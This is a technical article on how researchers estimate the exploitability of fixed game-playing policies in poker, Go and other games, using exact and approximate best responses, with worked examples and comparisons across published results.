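# Estimating how exploitable a fixed policy is with approximate best responses

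## What exploitability is and why it has to be estimated

In game theory, a policy specifies what a player does in every situation that can arise in a game. Its exploitability is how much more it loses to the opponent that does best against it than an optimal policy would lose to its own best opponent. Researchers use this measure to grade game-playing programs by their worst case, mainly in games where two players have opposed interests, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. A computer can calculate exploitability exactly in a small game, but the calculation would take too long in a large one. Researchers instead look for an opponent that beats the policy by as much as possible and use its winnings to set a minimum for the policy's exploitability.

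Tournament results, the obvious alternative to exploitability, depend on which programs enter. They may not even produce a ranking, since program A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, as Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*. Exploitability doesn't depend on a pool of entrants, but it is a poor guide to general playing strength. Schmid also notes that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

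### Policies and optimal play

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player wins whatever the other loses. One example is rock-paper-scissors played for one point. Its players choose at the same moment, which is equivalent to the first player writing down a choice and hiding it before the second player chooses. The second player then faces three possible situations, one for each hidden choice, and cannot tell them apart.

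Everything a player has observed so far makes up that player's information state, and a policy may depend on nothing else. In poker the information state contains the player's own cards, the public cards and the betting, but not the opponent's cards. In chess and Go, where nothing is hidden, it is simply the history of the game. Formally, a policy $\pi_i$ for player $i$ assigns to each information state a probability distribution over the legal actions. (Game theorists usually write "strategy" and "information set" for the same two things.)

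How exploitable a policy is depends on the probabilities it gives to its actions. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who knows it, while a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. Optimal play may require randomising when a game has hidden information, whereas a game with nothing hidden always has an optimal policy that never randomises.

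An "optimal" policy here means one that belongs to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also secures the highest possible expected payoff against a worst-case opponent, and every equilibrium yields the same expected payoff. That payoff is the game value, $v_1$ for the first player and $v_2 = -v_1$ for the second; the equality follows from a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. A player who uses an equilibrium policy in each seat and plays both seats equally often cannot lose on average against any opponent. These guarantees do not carry over to games with three or more players, which is one reason most of the work covers two-player games.

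### Best response, exploitability and NashConv

Call the fixed policy under examination the target. A best response to the target is the opponent policy with the highest expected payoff against it. Write $u_i(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff when the two players use $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and $b_2(\pi_1)$ for the second player's best response to $\pi_1$. For a target in the first seat, the definition that Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, use is

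$$e_1(\pi_1) = v_1 - u_1(\pi_1, b_2(\pi_1)).$$

The exploitability of a fixed policy is the game value minus what the policy gets against an opponent playing the best response to it. It is zero for an optimal policy and positive for any other.

If a target plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, earning $0.50 - 0.25 = 0.25$ points a round. Always playing rock earns $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$, and always playing scissors earns $0.25 - 0.50 = -0.25$. A mixture of the three earns a weighted average of these figures, which can't be more than 0.25, so always playing paper is the best response. The game value is zero, so the target's exploitability is 0.25.

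In a large game the value $v_1$ is usually out of reach as well, and the formula looks useless. It becomes usable if the target plays both seats, with policy $\pi_1$ in the first and $\pi_2$ in the second. Average the exploitability over the seats:

$$e(\pi) = \frac{v_1 - u_1(\pi_1, b_2(\pi_1)) + v_2 - u_2(b_1(\pi_2), \pi_2)}{2}.$$

Since $v_1 + v_2 = 0$, the game values cancel. And since the target's loss is its opponent's gain, what remains is

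$$e(\pi) = \frac{u_2(\pi_1, b_2(\pi_1)) + u_1(b_1(\pi_2), \pi_2)}{2},$$

the average winnings of the best response over the two seats. Nobody has to know what optimal play would earn. (A target that only ever sits in one seat gets no such relief. An estimate for it needs the game value, or at least a bound on the game value.)

Many papers report a related quantity, NashConv, which is the sum over players of what each could gain by switching to a best response:

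$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \big[u_i(b_i(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the other player's policy. In a zero-sum game the subtracted terms add up to zero, so with two players NashConv is exactly twice the exploitability.

That factor of two makes tables easy to misread. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduces published results, had to convert figures to a common measure because some of the original works use one measure and some use the other. For the same limit poker policy, which folds every hand, Johanson and colleagues list 750 thousandths of a big blind (poker's larger forced bet), while Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, list 1,500 because they report NashConv.

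The meaning of "exploitability" also varies between papers. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for the worst-case return itself, and "total exploitability" for NashConv. Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, measure how much the other player would gain by switching from its current policy to a best response. Suppose the target above currently faces an opponent who always plays scissors. By their definition, the target's exploitability is 0.5, because the opponent's return would rise from −0.25 to 0.25. Measured from the game value, it is still 0.25. Summed over the two players, both definitions give 1.25 for this pair of policies.

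### Why any exploiter gives a lower bound

An exploiter is any opponent built or trained to win as much as possible against the target. A best response is a legal policy with the highest expected payoff against the target, so no legal exploiter can win more than it does in expectation. The target's exploitability is therefore at least as large as any legal exploiter's expected winnings.

For the rock-paper-scissors target, whose exploitability is 0.25, four exploiters give these bounds:

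| Exploiter | Expected winnings per round | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | Exploitability is at least 0.25 (exact) |
| 70% paper, 30% rock | 0.175 | Exploitability is at least 0.175 |
| Always rock | 0 | Nothing new |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | Nothing new |

All four bounds are valid, but the last two are uninformative because exploitability is never negative. A researcher who had tried only rock and scissors would have found no weakness in a policy that loses a quarter of a point per round to paper. The 70/30 mixture exposes the weakness but understates it by 30%, and the figure 0.175 alone is not enough to detect the shortfall. Judging an estimate's tightness, meaning how close it is to the true value, requires further evidence, such as an upper bound.

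The argument holds only if the exploiter is legal and the figure is an expectation. A legal exploiter acts only on its own information state. It may know the target's full policy, as the definition of a best response assumes, but it may not see the target's hidden cards or know in advance how the target's random choices will turn out. The figure must be an expectation, or long-run average, because average winnings over a few hundred hands can easily exceed it by luck.

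An exploiter's winnings are a valid bound even if it uses a crude rule of thumb or false assumptions about how the game will continue. For example, the exploiter in Lisý and Bowling's (2016) *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* assumes that nobody will bet again after its next action, which is often wrong. Timbers and colleagues extend the point to an exploiter that plans against an inaccurate copy of the target. The inaccuracy makes the exploiter weaker, but the bound holds as long as its winnings are measured against the real target.

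An approximate best response is an exploiter that researchers find by search or learning. Despite the name, it is not guaranteed to be close to the best response.

### Fixing the target leaves a single-agent problem

Finding an equilibrium is hard partly because each player's best choice depends on the other's, and both keep changing. When finding a best response, the target's policy is fixed, so the exploiter can treat the target's moves as chance, like the shuffle of the deck. The exploiter then has to maximise its expected payoff in an environment with fixed probabilities. This is the standard problem of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions give high payoffs, and the optimal policy in that environment is a best response. Tree search also works here, again because the target's policy is fixed. At least one best response never randomises, as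 always-paper illustrates, so the exploiter can look for one best action in each information state.

In poker, unlike in chess, a best response from some position onwards depends on how the target has played so far as well as how it will play from there, because its earlier actions are evidence about its hidden cards. The target's range is the probability of each private hand it could hold, given those actions. An exploiter with access to the target's policy can compute the range exactly by Bayes' rule. After each of the target's actions, it multiplies the probability of every hand by the probability that the target would have taken that action with that hand, then rescales the results to sum to one.

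Suppose a target has a strong hand 20% of the time, always raises with it, and raises with a quarter of its weak hands. It then raises with a strong hand in 20% of all deals and with a weak hand in another 20%, so a raise increases the probability that its hand is strong from 20% to 50%. In hold'em, the same update covers at most 1,326 two-card hands, which is little work for a computer.

### Hold'em, and the size of the calculation

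Much of the research uses heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Before each hand, one player puts a forced bet called the big blind into the pot, and the other puts in a small blind of half that size. The players swap these roles every hand. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. A player may fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's chips (a "check" if there is nothing to match), or raise. Three public cards then go face up on the table, followed by a fourth and a fifth, with a round of betting after each deal. If neither player has folded after the fourth round, the player who can make the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public cards wins the pot. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of every raise. In no-limit, a player may bet any amount up to their whole stack, which is 200 big blinds in the version that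 the Annual Computer Poker Competition has used since 2010.

Results are reported in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mBB/h (some papers write mbb/g or mb/g). A player who folds every hand loses 500 after posting the small blind and 1,000 after posting the big blind, provided the opponent doesn't fold first, so the average loss is 750 mBB/h. A program with an exploitability above 750 would do better in its worst case by folding every hand. For comparison, Johanson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a strong professional should aim to win at least 50 mBB/h, and Lisý and Bowling note that the margin in each match among the top three programs in the 2016 competition was less than 24 mBB/h.

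Exploitability is hard to calculate exactly in large games because they have so many positions. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted $3.16 \times 10^{17}$ game states in limit hold'em, where a game state includes both players' cards. Grouping the states that a player cannot tell apart leaves $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, about a thousandth as many, because a player who sees seven cards in the last round could be facing any of 990 hands. The textbook way to compute a best response visits every game state once. Using an earlier, higher count, Johanson and colleagues estimated that this would take ten years on a machine that handles three billion states a second. With the 2013 count, it would take a little over three years. They found a faster method, and exact calculation is now feasible for limit hold'em.

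No shortcut of that kind makes the no-limit game tractable. The competition's version has $6.3 \times 10^{164}$ game states and $6.4 \times 10^{161}$ decision points, or $2.8 \times 10^{160}$ after merging cards that differ only in ways that cannot matter. At three billion states a second, one pass through the game states would take more than $10^{147}$ years. Go is similarly large, with roughly $10^{170}$ decision points by the estimate Timbers and colleagues cite.

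These counts somewhat overstate the strategic difficulty. In 2009 the competition's no-limit game had blinds of \$1 and \$2, a stack of \$400, and about $10^{48}$ decision points. In 2010 the blinds rose to \$50 and \$100 and the stack to \$20,000. The stack was still 200 big blinds, but the number of decision points grew to $10^{161}$, almost entirely because players could choose among more bet sizes. Johanson doubts that a program gains much by distinguishing a \$99 bet from a \$101 bet.

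Programs therefore work with an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that merges similar hands or allows only a few bet sizes. An exploiter can also save effort by considering only a few bet sizes. As long as it plays them in the full game against the real target, it is still a legal exploiter and its expected winnings are still a lower bound, though perhaps a looser one. The two main approaches to no-limit hold'em, local best response (which looks one action ahead) and exploiters trained by reinforcement learning, both do this.

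## Deciding what is being measured

An exploiter's winnings bound the exploitability of one policy, in one game, under one set of payoffs. Researchers have to settle these three things, and what the exploiter may know and do, before the search begins. Even seemingly minor details can matter. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an exploiter that consistently beat a version of the Go program KataGo that had one extra rule about when it may pass, but lost to the version without that rule.

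### Which policy is the target

Strong Go and chess programs usually combine a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a tree search that uses the network to look ahead. The network can also play without search, but that is a different policy. One of Wang and colleagues' exploiters won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network alone, but 15% when KataGo searched just eight positions per move.

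The amount of search is therefore part of the policy. It is better stated as a number of positions per move than as a time limit, because a time limit gives a different policy on a faster computer. Even the number of positions doesn't fully determine the policy. KataGo, for example, tends to play worse when it spreads the same search over more parallel threads.

How a policy generates its random choices affects how exploitable it is. Suppose a program picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. If its random-number generator restarts from the same seed before every round, it makes the same choice each time, and an opponent who knows that choice wins every round. A researcher who fixes the seed to make an experiment repeatable can therefore accidentally measure a different, much weaker policy.

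Memory between games is harder to deal with. The definition of exploitability assumes that the target plays every game by the same policy, but some programs adapt to their opponents or reuse earlier calculations. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows that asking such a program what it would do in each situation can give the wrong answer. In its example, the first player secretly chooses heads or tails. A public coin toss then puts the second player in situation A or B, and the second player also chooses heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The second player can't be exploited as long as the probabilities of heads in A and in B average one half, for example by always choosing heads in A and tails in B.

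PlayCache, a toy program playing in the second seat, chooses heads in whichever situation it encounters first and tails in the other, then keeps those choices. A researcher who queries it about A and then B gets heads and tails, and one who starts with B gets the reverse. Both policies have zero exploitability. Yet in its first real game PlayCache plays heads whatever the coin shows, so an opponent who opens with heads is certain to win. In this example the weakness lasts only one game, because PlayCache's choices are fixed after that.

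The example also matters for practical search algorithms. Online Outcome Sampling recalculates its policy during play, concentrating on the current situation. When Šustr and colleagues imitated it in the same coin game, each recalculated policy had an exploitability of about 0.001. But the policy the program actually played combined the choice in A from one calculation with the choice in B from another, and its exploitability was 0.17 even after a million iterations. A researcher who checked only the individual calculations would have missed nearly all of this weakness.

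If a program carries memory from game to game, the simplest approach is to wipe it after each game. The estimate then applies only when the program's users also wipe its memory after each game. The alternative is to treat a series of games as one long game and search for a policy that exploits the program over the whole series, but the size of that long game grows exponentially with the number of games in it.

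### What the exploiter may know and do

Exploiters often have less information about the target than a best response would. The exploiter in *Approximate Exploitability* queries the target for its action probabilities during search. If the target returns only a single action, the exploiter can repeat the query many times or use a model trained to imitate the target. Wang and colleagues let their exploiters run KataGo's network on any position but not read its internal weights, which is roughly the access anyone has when they can run a copy of a program.

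An inaccurate model of the target can make the lower bound much looser. The exploiter that won 15% of games against the eight-position KataGo planned as if KataGo did not search. When it also simulated KataGo's search, which took more computation, it won 88%.

The opposite problem is a bound that assumes more knowledge than any real opponent will have. Johanson and colleagues calculated how much an opponent could win against poker programs, but they think an opponent is unlikely to win the full amounts without having the complete policy in advance.

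Some evaluations restrict the opponents instead. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of programs for the strategy game StarCraft II, uses an agent's worst result against a fixed pool of reference agents. That would be a true worst case only if the pool contained every possible policy.

Researchers also have to decide whether a better player counts as an exploiter. It does when they are measuring exploitability, but Wang and colleagues wanted evidence of a specific weakness in KataGo. They therefore tracked how much time their exploiters needed for training and for choosing moves, since training KataGo for longer could have produced a player that beats the original. They also looked for exploiters that beat KataGo but lose to players that KataGo beats.

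### Rules and payoffs

The scale of the payoffs also changes the reported number. Suppose an exploiter wins 90% of its games over both seats and loses the rest. The published version of *Approximate Exploitability* scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so the exploiter averages 0.8 points a game. The paper's 2020 preprint scores a loss as 0, so the same exploiter averages 0.9, only 0.4 above the even score of 0.5. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting video games, uses the exploiter's win rate, which can be as high as 50% against an unexploitable policy.

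The preprint's Go experiment shows that the rules can matter far more than this. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the game ends when both pass. The board often still holds "dead" stones, which their owner could not save if play continued. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring, but most computer Go environments leave them on the board.

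For the preprint, Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. Even without search, its network won every game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. Their exploiter still found a highly effective way to beat it, however much search AlphaZero used. The exploiter avoided passing until the board was almost full. Both players then passed, and the automatic count gave the exploiter the win, although AlphaZero would have won under human scoring.

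This was arguably a real flaw. The network gave itself a high chance of winning right up to the end, which was wrong under the rules in force. In one instance a longer search found the problem and cut AlphaZero's estimated chance of winning to 0.23, but the search had by then put so much weight on passing that AlphaZero passed anyway. Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that AlphaZero had seen such boards only at the very start of its training, when it learned that the automatic count scored them as losses, and had since forgotten this.

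The exploit can also reasonably be called an artefact. A human referee would have given AlphaZero the game, so the exploit does little to show whether a strong human could beat the program at Go as people play it. Timbers and colleagues make this caveat themselves, comparing the exploit to a noise image that a classifier labels as a dog, which is less alarming than a picture of a dog that it labels as a car.

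Each reading is correct for its own version of the game. The exploiter's winnings are a valid lower bound on the target's exploitability under automatic scoring, but they give no bound under human scoring, which would require training a new exploiter. The sensible choice is the rules the target will face in use. Wang and colleagues replied to a similar objection that KataGo had lost under rules it was trained and configured to use.

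### What match results miss

The 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition allows an unusually clear comparison between match results and exploitability. Johanson and colleagues used their faster best-response method to calculate the exact exploitability of seven of the competition's limit hold'em programs. The table also gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, with 95% confidence intervals. All figures are in mBB/h.

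| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

The match results did not show how exploitable the programs were. Four programs came within 10 mBB/h of Rockhopper in the matches, but their exploitabilities ranged from 135 to 399. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either Hyperborean program.

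Rockhopper's expected winnings are also lower bounds on its opponents' exploitability, but very loose ones. It won about 9 mBB/h from PULPO, while a best response would have won 399. Even Littlerock, which lost heavily, lost less than a fifth of what a best response would have won from it.

Testing a policy against a stronger opponent doesn't necessarily show how exploitable it is, because even an equilibrium opponent may fail to exploit most of its mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. The preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* has a less extreme example from Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck. A nearly optimal policy won 0.72 points per game from a program trained by reinforcement learning, while a best response would have won 2.39.

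Tests against fixed opponents can also reward brittle agents that specialise in exploiting those opponents' flaws. This is partly why *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact exploitability in its evaluation.

Still, a program that has to beat known opponents should be tested against those opponents. PULPO won the competition's 2010 bankroll event, where the aim was to win as much as possible from the other entrants, although only one of the seven programs in the table is more exploitable. It never randomises and is not designed to approximate an equilibrium. Its design allows higher exploitability in return for larger winnings against weak opponents.

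The two measures can also rank versions of the same program in opposite orders. *Approximate Exploitability* compares two AlphaZero variants for Go that differ in how they learned to estimate the value of a position. One won 23% of its games against the other, but a trained exploiter won about 20% of its games against this weaker variant and about 40% against the stronger one. The exploiter's win rates are lower bounds, so a better exploiter could reverse the order. Timbers and colleagues call the measures complementary and leave developers to judge how realistic the worst case is. If outsiders can't probe the program freely, match results may deserve more weight.

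Reporting both measures takes little extra work when the pool already exists. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports both for 43 hand-written programs, along with a third measure, how easily a learning algorithm can predict their moves.

### One winning line is enough

Exploitability is least informative for a deterministic policy in a game with no hidden information. A deterministic chess or Go program always gives the same reply to the same moves, so an exploiter that finds one winning sequence can repeat it to win every game.

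Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and draws are impossible. From each seat, the best response either wins every game or loses every game. Exploitability is the average of the best response's results from the two seats, and it can't be negative, so it is 1 if the best response wins from both seats and 0 if it wins from only one. Allowing draws adds one more possible value, 0.5.

Optimal play in Go is so far out of reach that researchers can be almost sure, before measuring anything, that a deterministic Go program will lose to some sequence of moves as either Black or White, giving it an exploitability of 1. This is why, in Schmid's comparison, a strong program scores no better than one that always resigns. Random variation in a program's search can lower its exploitability, since a winning sequence may not work every time, but the measure still doesn't account for how hard that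 sequence was to find.

### Learning curves as a measure of difficulty

*Approximate Exploitability* proposes using the exploiter's learning curve, which plots its winnings against its amount of training, to measure how hard a policy is to exploit. The curve's height gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, and its shape shows how much training the exploiter needed to reach that bound.

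The test case was a pair of Leduc poker policies with nearly equal exploitability. One folds every hand and has an exploitability of 1. The other comes from only seven iterations of CFR+, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium through repeated self-play, and has an exploitability of 1.01. The learning curves differed because the CFR+ policy was harder to beat than the always-fold policy, against which the exploiter only has to learn to bet.

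The Go experiment with AlphaZero also supports the idea. The exploiter succeeded at every level of search but took significantly longer when AlphaZero searched more.

But a learning curve also depends on the exploiter. A different algorithm, network or starting point could find the same weakness much sooner, so comparisons between targets require the same exploiter with the same settings, as *FightLadder* recommends. A weak target can also produce a flat curve. In chess, the preprint's exploiter beat a version of AlphaZero trained on 50,000 batches, but not versions trained on 100,000 or more. Yet the final network alone could not beat the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, and with search it could not beat Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues believe their exploiter, which started from random network weights, never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing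 to learn from.

### More players, or payoffs that do not sum to zero

If the payoffs do not sum to zero, an opponent may raise its own payoff without lowering the target's, or lower both. Researchers then have to choose between an exploiter that maximises its own payoff and one that minimises the target's. They also have to measure each player's payoff before anyone deviates, because those payoffs no longer cancel.

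*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses a common formula for exploitability with three or more players, NashConv divided by the number of players. The result is still zero at a Nash equilibrium, but a player who uses an equilibrium policy in such a game can lose. Facebook AI illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand game, where each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If the players choose their points from different equilibria, those points may be bunched together. Schmid finds no consensus on what should replace the Nash equilibrium as the standard for multiplayer games.

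Researchers often fill every seat but one with copies of the target and put an exploiter in the remaining seat. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) did this in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, using both a trained agent and expert humans as exploiters. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which players compete for territory and usually need one another's help to win. The break-even score is a seventh of the total, or 14.3%, so only the excess over 14.3% counts as exploitation.

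In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) do the same for three-player Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. They trained a separate exploiter for each seat, against two copies of their program, Solly. The exploiters won about 1 unit per round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones. Dewey and colleagues rightly call their estimate a lower bound, but it applies only to what one opponent can win from two Sollys. Two opponents cooperating against a single Solly might together win more from it. To find out, researchers would have to train the pair together and reward both for Solly's losses.

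## Computing the exact best response where the game allows it

A computer can calculate the exact best response to a fixed target if it can work through every situation in the game. This gives the target's exploitability rather than just a lower bound on it, so researchers prefer the exact method wherever it is feasible and judge approximate methods by how close they come to its result. The exact method requires the rules of the game, the target's action probabilities in every information state, and enough time and memory for one pass through the game.

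### Walking the game tree

A game can be drawn as a tree that branches at every deal and every action and ends in final positions with known payoffs. The program starts at the root and follows every branch down, computing each position's reach probability, which is the product of the probabilities of all the deals and target's actions that lead to it. This product leaves out the exploiter's actions because the program hasn't chosen them yet.

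The program calculates values from the end of the game back to the root of the tree. At the end of the game, for each hand the exploiter could hold, it multiplies the payoff against each possible target hand by the reach probability and adds up the results. Where chance or the target acts, it adds up the values of the branches, which already include the probabilities. Where the exploiter acts, it keeps the largest value and records the action that gave it. The value at the root is the best response's expected winnings. The program then repeats the process for the other seat, and the average of the two values is the exploitability.

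Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player checks or bets one more chip. If the first player bets, the second folds or calls. If the first player checks, the second checks too or bets, and after a bet the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot. Suppose the target picks each of its two options half the time, whatever its card.

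When the exploiter holds the king in the second seat and the target checks, the target must hold the jack or the queen. All six deals are equally likely and the target checks half the time, so each of these hands has a reach probability of $\tfrac16 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac1{12}$. If the exploiter checks, it wins one chip from either hand, which is worth $2 \times \tfrac1{12} \times 1 = \tfrac2{12}$. If it bets, the target loses one chip when it folds and two when it calls, or 1.5 on average. Betting is worth $2 \times \tfrac1{12} \times 1.5 = \tfrac3{12}$, so the exploiter should bet.

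The same calculation for every card gives these values, in chips weighted by reach probability:

| Exploiter's card | Target checks: check | Target checks: bet | Target bets: fold | Target bets: call | Sum of the better choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 2/12 | 3/12 | −2/12 | 4/12 | 7/12 |
| Queen | 0 | 1/12 | −2/12 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Jack | −2/12 | −1/12 | −2/12 | −4/12 | −3/12 |

The last column adds up to 5/12, so the best response wins about 0.417 chips per game from the second seat. From the first seat it wins 0.5. The target's exploitability is the average of the two, 0.458, which matches the 0.4583 that *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* lists for random play in Kuhn poker. Known values like this are convenient for testing new code.

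The program has to add up each action's value across the target's possible hands before it picks the exploiter's action. With the queen, calling a bet wins two chips from the jack and loses two to the king, so it is worth 0, more than folding. A faulty program might pick the best action separately for each target hand, calling against the jack and folding against the king. That would be worth 1/12 and raise the second-seat total from 5/12 to 6/12, but it relies on seeing the target's card, which the rules don't allow.

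The reach probabilities are the target's range before rescaling, so they reflect how it has played. If the target always bet with the king and never with another card, the jack's reach probability after a bet would be zero. Calling with the queen would then be worth −4/12, and the best response would fold. The program can skip the rescaling because it doesn't change which action is best.

### How the method became fast enough for limit hold'em

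The textbook walk is too slow for a game as large as limit hold'em. Johanson and colleagues made it feasible with four changes, none of which uses approximation, so the result is still exact apart from rounding error.

Johanson and colleagues got their largest speedup by walking the public tree, which contains only the betting and the public cards. The textbook method deals with the exploiter's hands one at a time and looks up the target's policy again for each. These repeated lookups are unnecessary because the target can't see the exploiter's cards, so its action probabilities are the same whichever hand the exploiter holds. At each point in the public tree, the program passes down a list of reach probabilities, one for each target hand, and passes back a list of values, one for each exploiter hand. The Kuhn table works in the same way, with all three of the exploiter's cards handled together.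 In hold'em, where a player can have up to 1,326 hands, handling them together avoids up to 1,325 of every 1,326 lookups in a policy that may take up many gigabytes. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

Johanson and colleagues also sped up the comparison of hands at the end of the game. With five public cards on the table, each player could have any of 1,081 hands, and comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. Instead, they sorted the hands by strength and stepped through them from weakest to strongest, valuing each hand from running totals of the probability that the target's hand is weaker, equal or stronger.

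The two players can't hold the same card, so the program must exclude target hands that share a card with the exploiter's hand. If the exploiter holds the ace and king of spades, the program subtracts the probability of every target hand containing the ace and of every target hand containing the king. This subtracts the probability of the ace-king hand twice, so the program adds it back once. The work now grows in proportion to the number of hands instead of its square, apart from the sorting, which the program does once for each set of public cards. This evaluation ran 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair.

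The program can also use the symmetry between suits. Before any public cards appear, two hearts are worth exactly as much as the same two ranks in spades, so the program evaluates one deal from each group of equivalent deals and multiplies the result by the size of the group. This makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. Merging suits also explains why *StratFormer* (2026) counts 936 information states in Leduc poker, while *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) counts 288. The shortcut is valid only if the target plays equivalent hands in the same way. A neural network that hasn't learned this symmetry perfectly may play them differently, and computing its exact exploitability then requires the larger tree.

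Finally, once the program has the target's reach probabilities at the start of the second betting round, it can split the rest of the game into subgames, one for each combination of first-round betting and public cards, and solve them separately. Hold'em has 24,570 of these subgames over the two seats. They took about 4.5 minutes each, or 76 days of processor time in total. Dividing them among 72 processors doesn't reduce that total, but could finish the work in just over a day.

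As a check, Johanson and colleagues computed the exploitability of a policy that always raises. Their answer, 3,697.69 mBB/h, matched a figure that a poker forum member had worked out independently in 2007.

### Why exploitability inside an abstraction can mislead

Most competition programs of the time played the real game using a solution to an abstraction of it. Their developers could easily calculate exploitability inside the abstraction, but not in full hold'em. The faster method let Johanson and colleagues compare the two values.

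Johanson and colleagues took two abstractions of equal size and solved each with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the self-play algorithm from which CFR+ derives. Over billions of iterations, the policies became steadily less exploitable inside the abstraction. In the full game, their exploitability fell quickly at first, then rose slowly and steadily. The researchers call this a form of overfitting, like a classifier that keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. A plausible explanation is that the later iterations adapt the policy to opponents that, unlike real ones, can't tell the merged hands apart.

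The gap between the two measures can be large. In another of Johanson and colleagues' abstractions, an equilibrium policy lost 267 mBB/h to a best response in the full game, although no player restricted to the abstraction could exploit it. They then solved a version of this abstraction that paid the winner of each hand a 7% bonus, and the resulting policy lost only 261 in the full game with the true payoffs. The Polaris program, which played against humans in 2008, showed the same effect. Its version trained with a 7% bonus for winning had an exploitability of 227, against 235 for the version trained on the true payoffs. The differences are small, but a test inside the original abstraction would have ranked the policies in the opposite order.

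Exploitability inside an abstraction is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep. At best it is a loose lower bound on exploitability in the real game, and only if the abstraction keeps the real game's deals, payoffs and target behaviour.

Abstraction can still be useful for building programs. Earlier work on a toy poker game had found cases where a finer abstraction produced a much more exploitable policy, and researchers feared the same would happen in hold'em. Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of merging hands, and with each one, finer abstractions consistently gave less exploitable policies in the full game.

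The same distinction matters when a neural network learns the smaller game. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) solves a learned abstraction but calculates the resulting policy's exploitability in the original game. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) train policies partly on games generated by a learned model. To measure NashConv, they query the policy network in every information state and compute best responses with the true rules. The measured exploitability then correctly includes any weakness caused by errors in the learned model.

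### Exact figures for five larger games

Until recently, most researchers who trained game-playing agents by reinforcement learning had exact exploitability figures only for very small games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) surveyed such work and found no exact figure for a game with more than 24,576 information states. They released software called exp-a-spiel that computes exact exploitability for five games with millions of information states.

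In the version of Liar's Dice they use, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns making higher and higher claims about how many of the four dice show a given number, until one challenges the other. The remaining games are Tic-Tac-Toe and Hex, both played on three-by-three boards with the opponent's moves hidden. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. In both games, a player who tries to move into an occupied cell gets another try under the classical rules and loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

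| Game | Game states | Information states | Game value for first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two five-sided dice each) | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

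Dark Hex has a game value of 1, which means that the first player can always win. A best response therefore beats every second-seat policy, even an optimal one, so any difference in exploitability between two Dark Hex programs comes from how they play the first seat.

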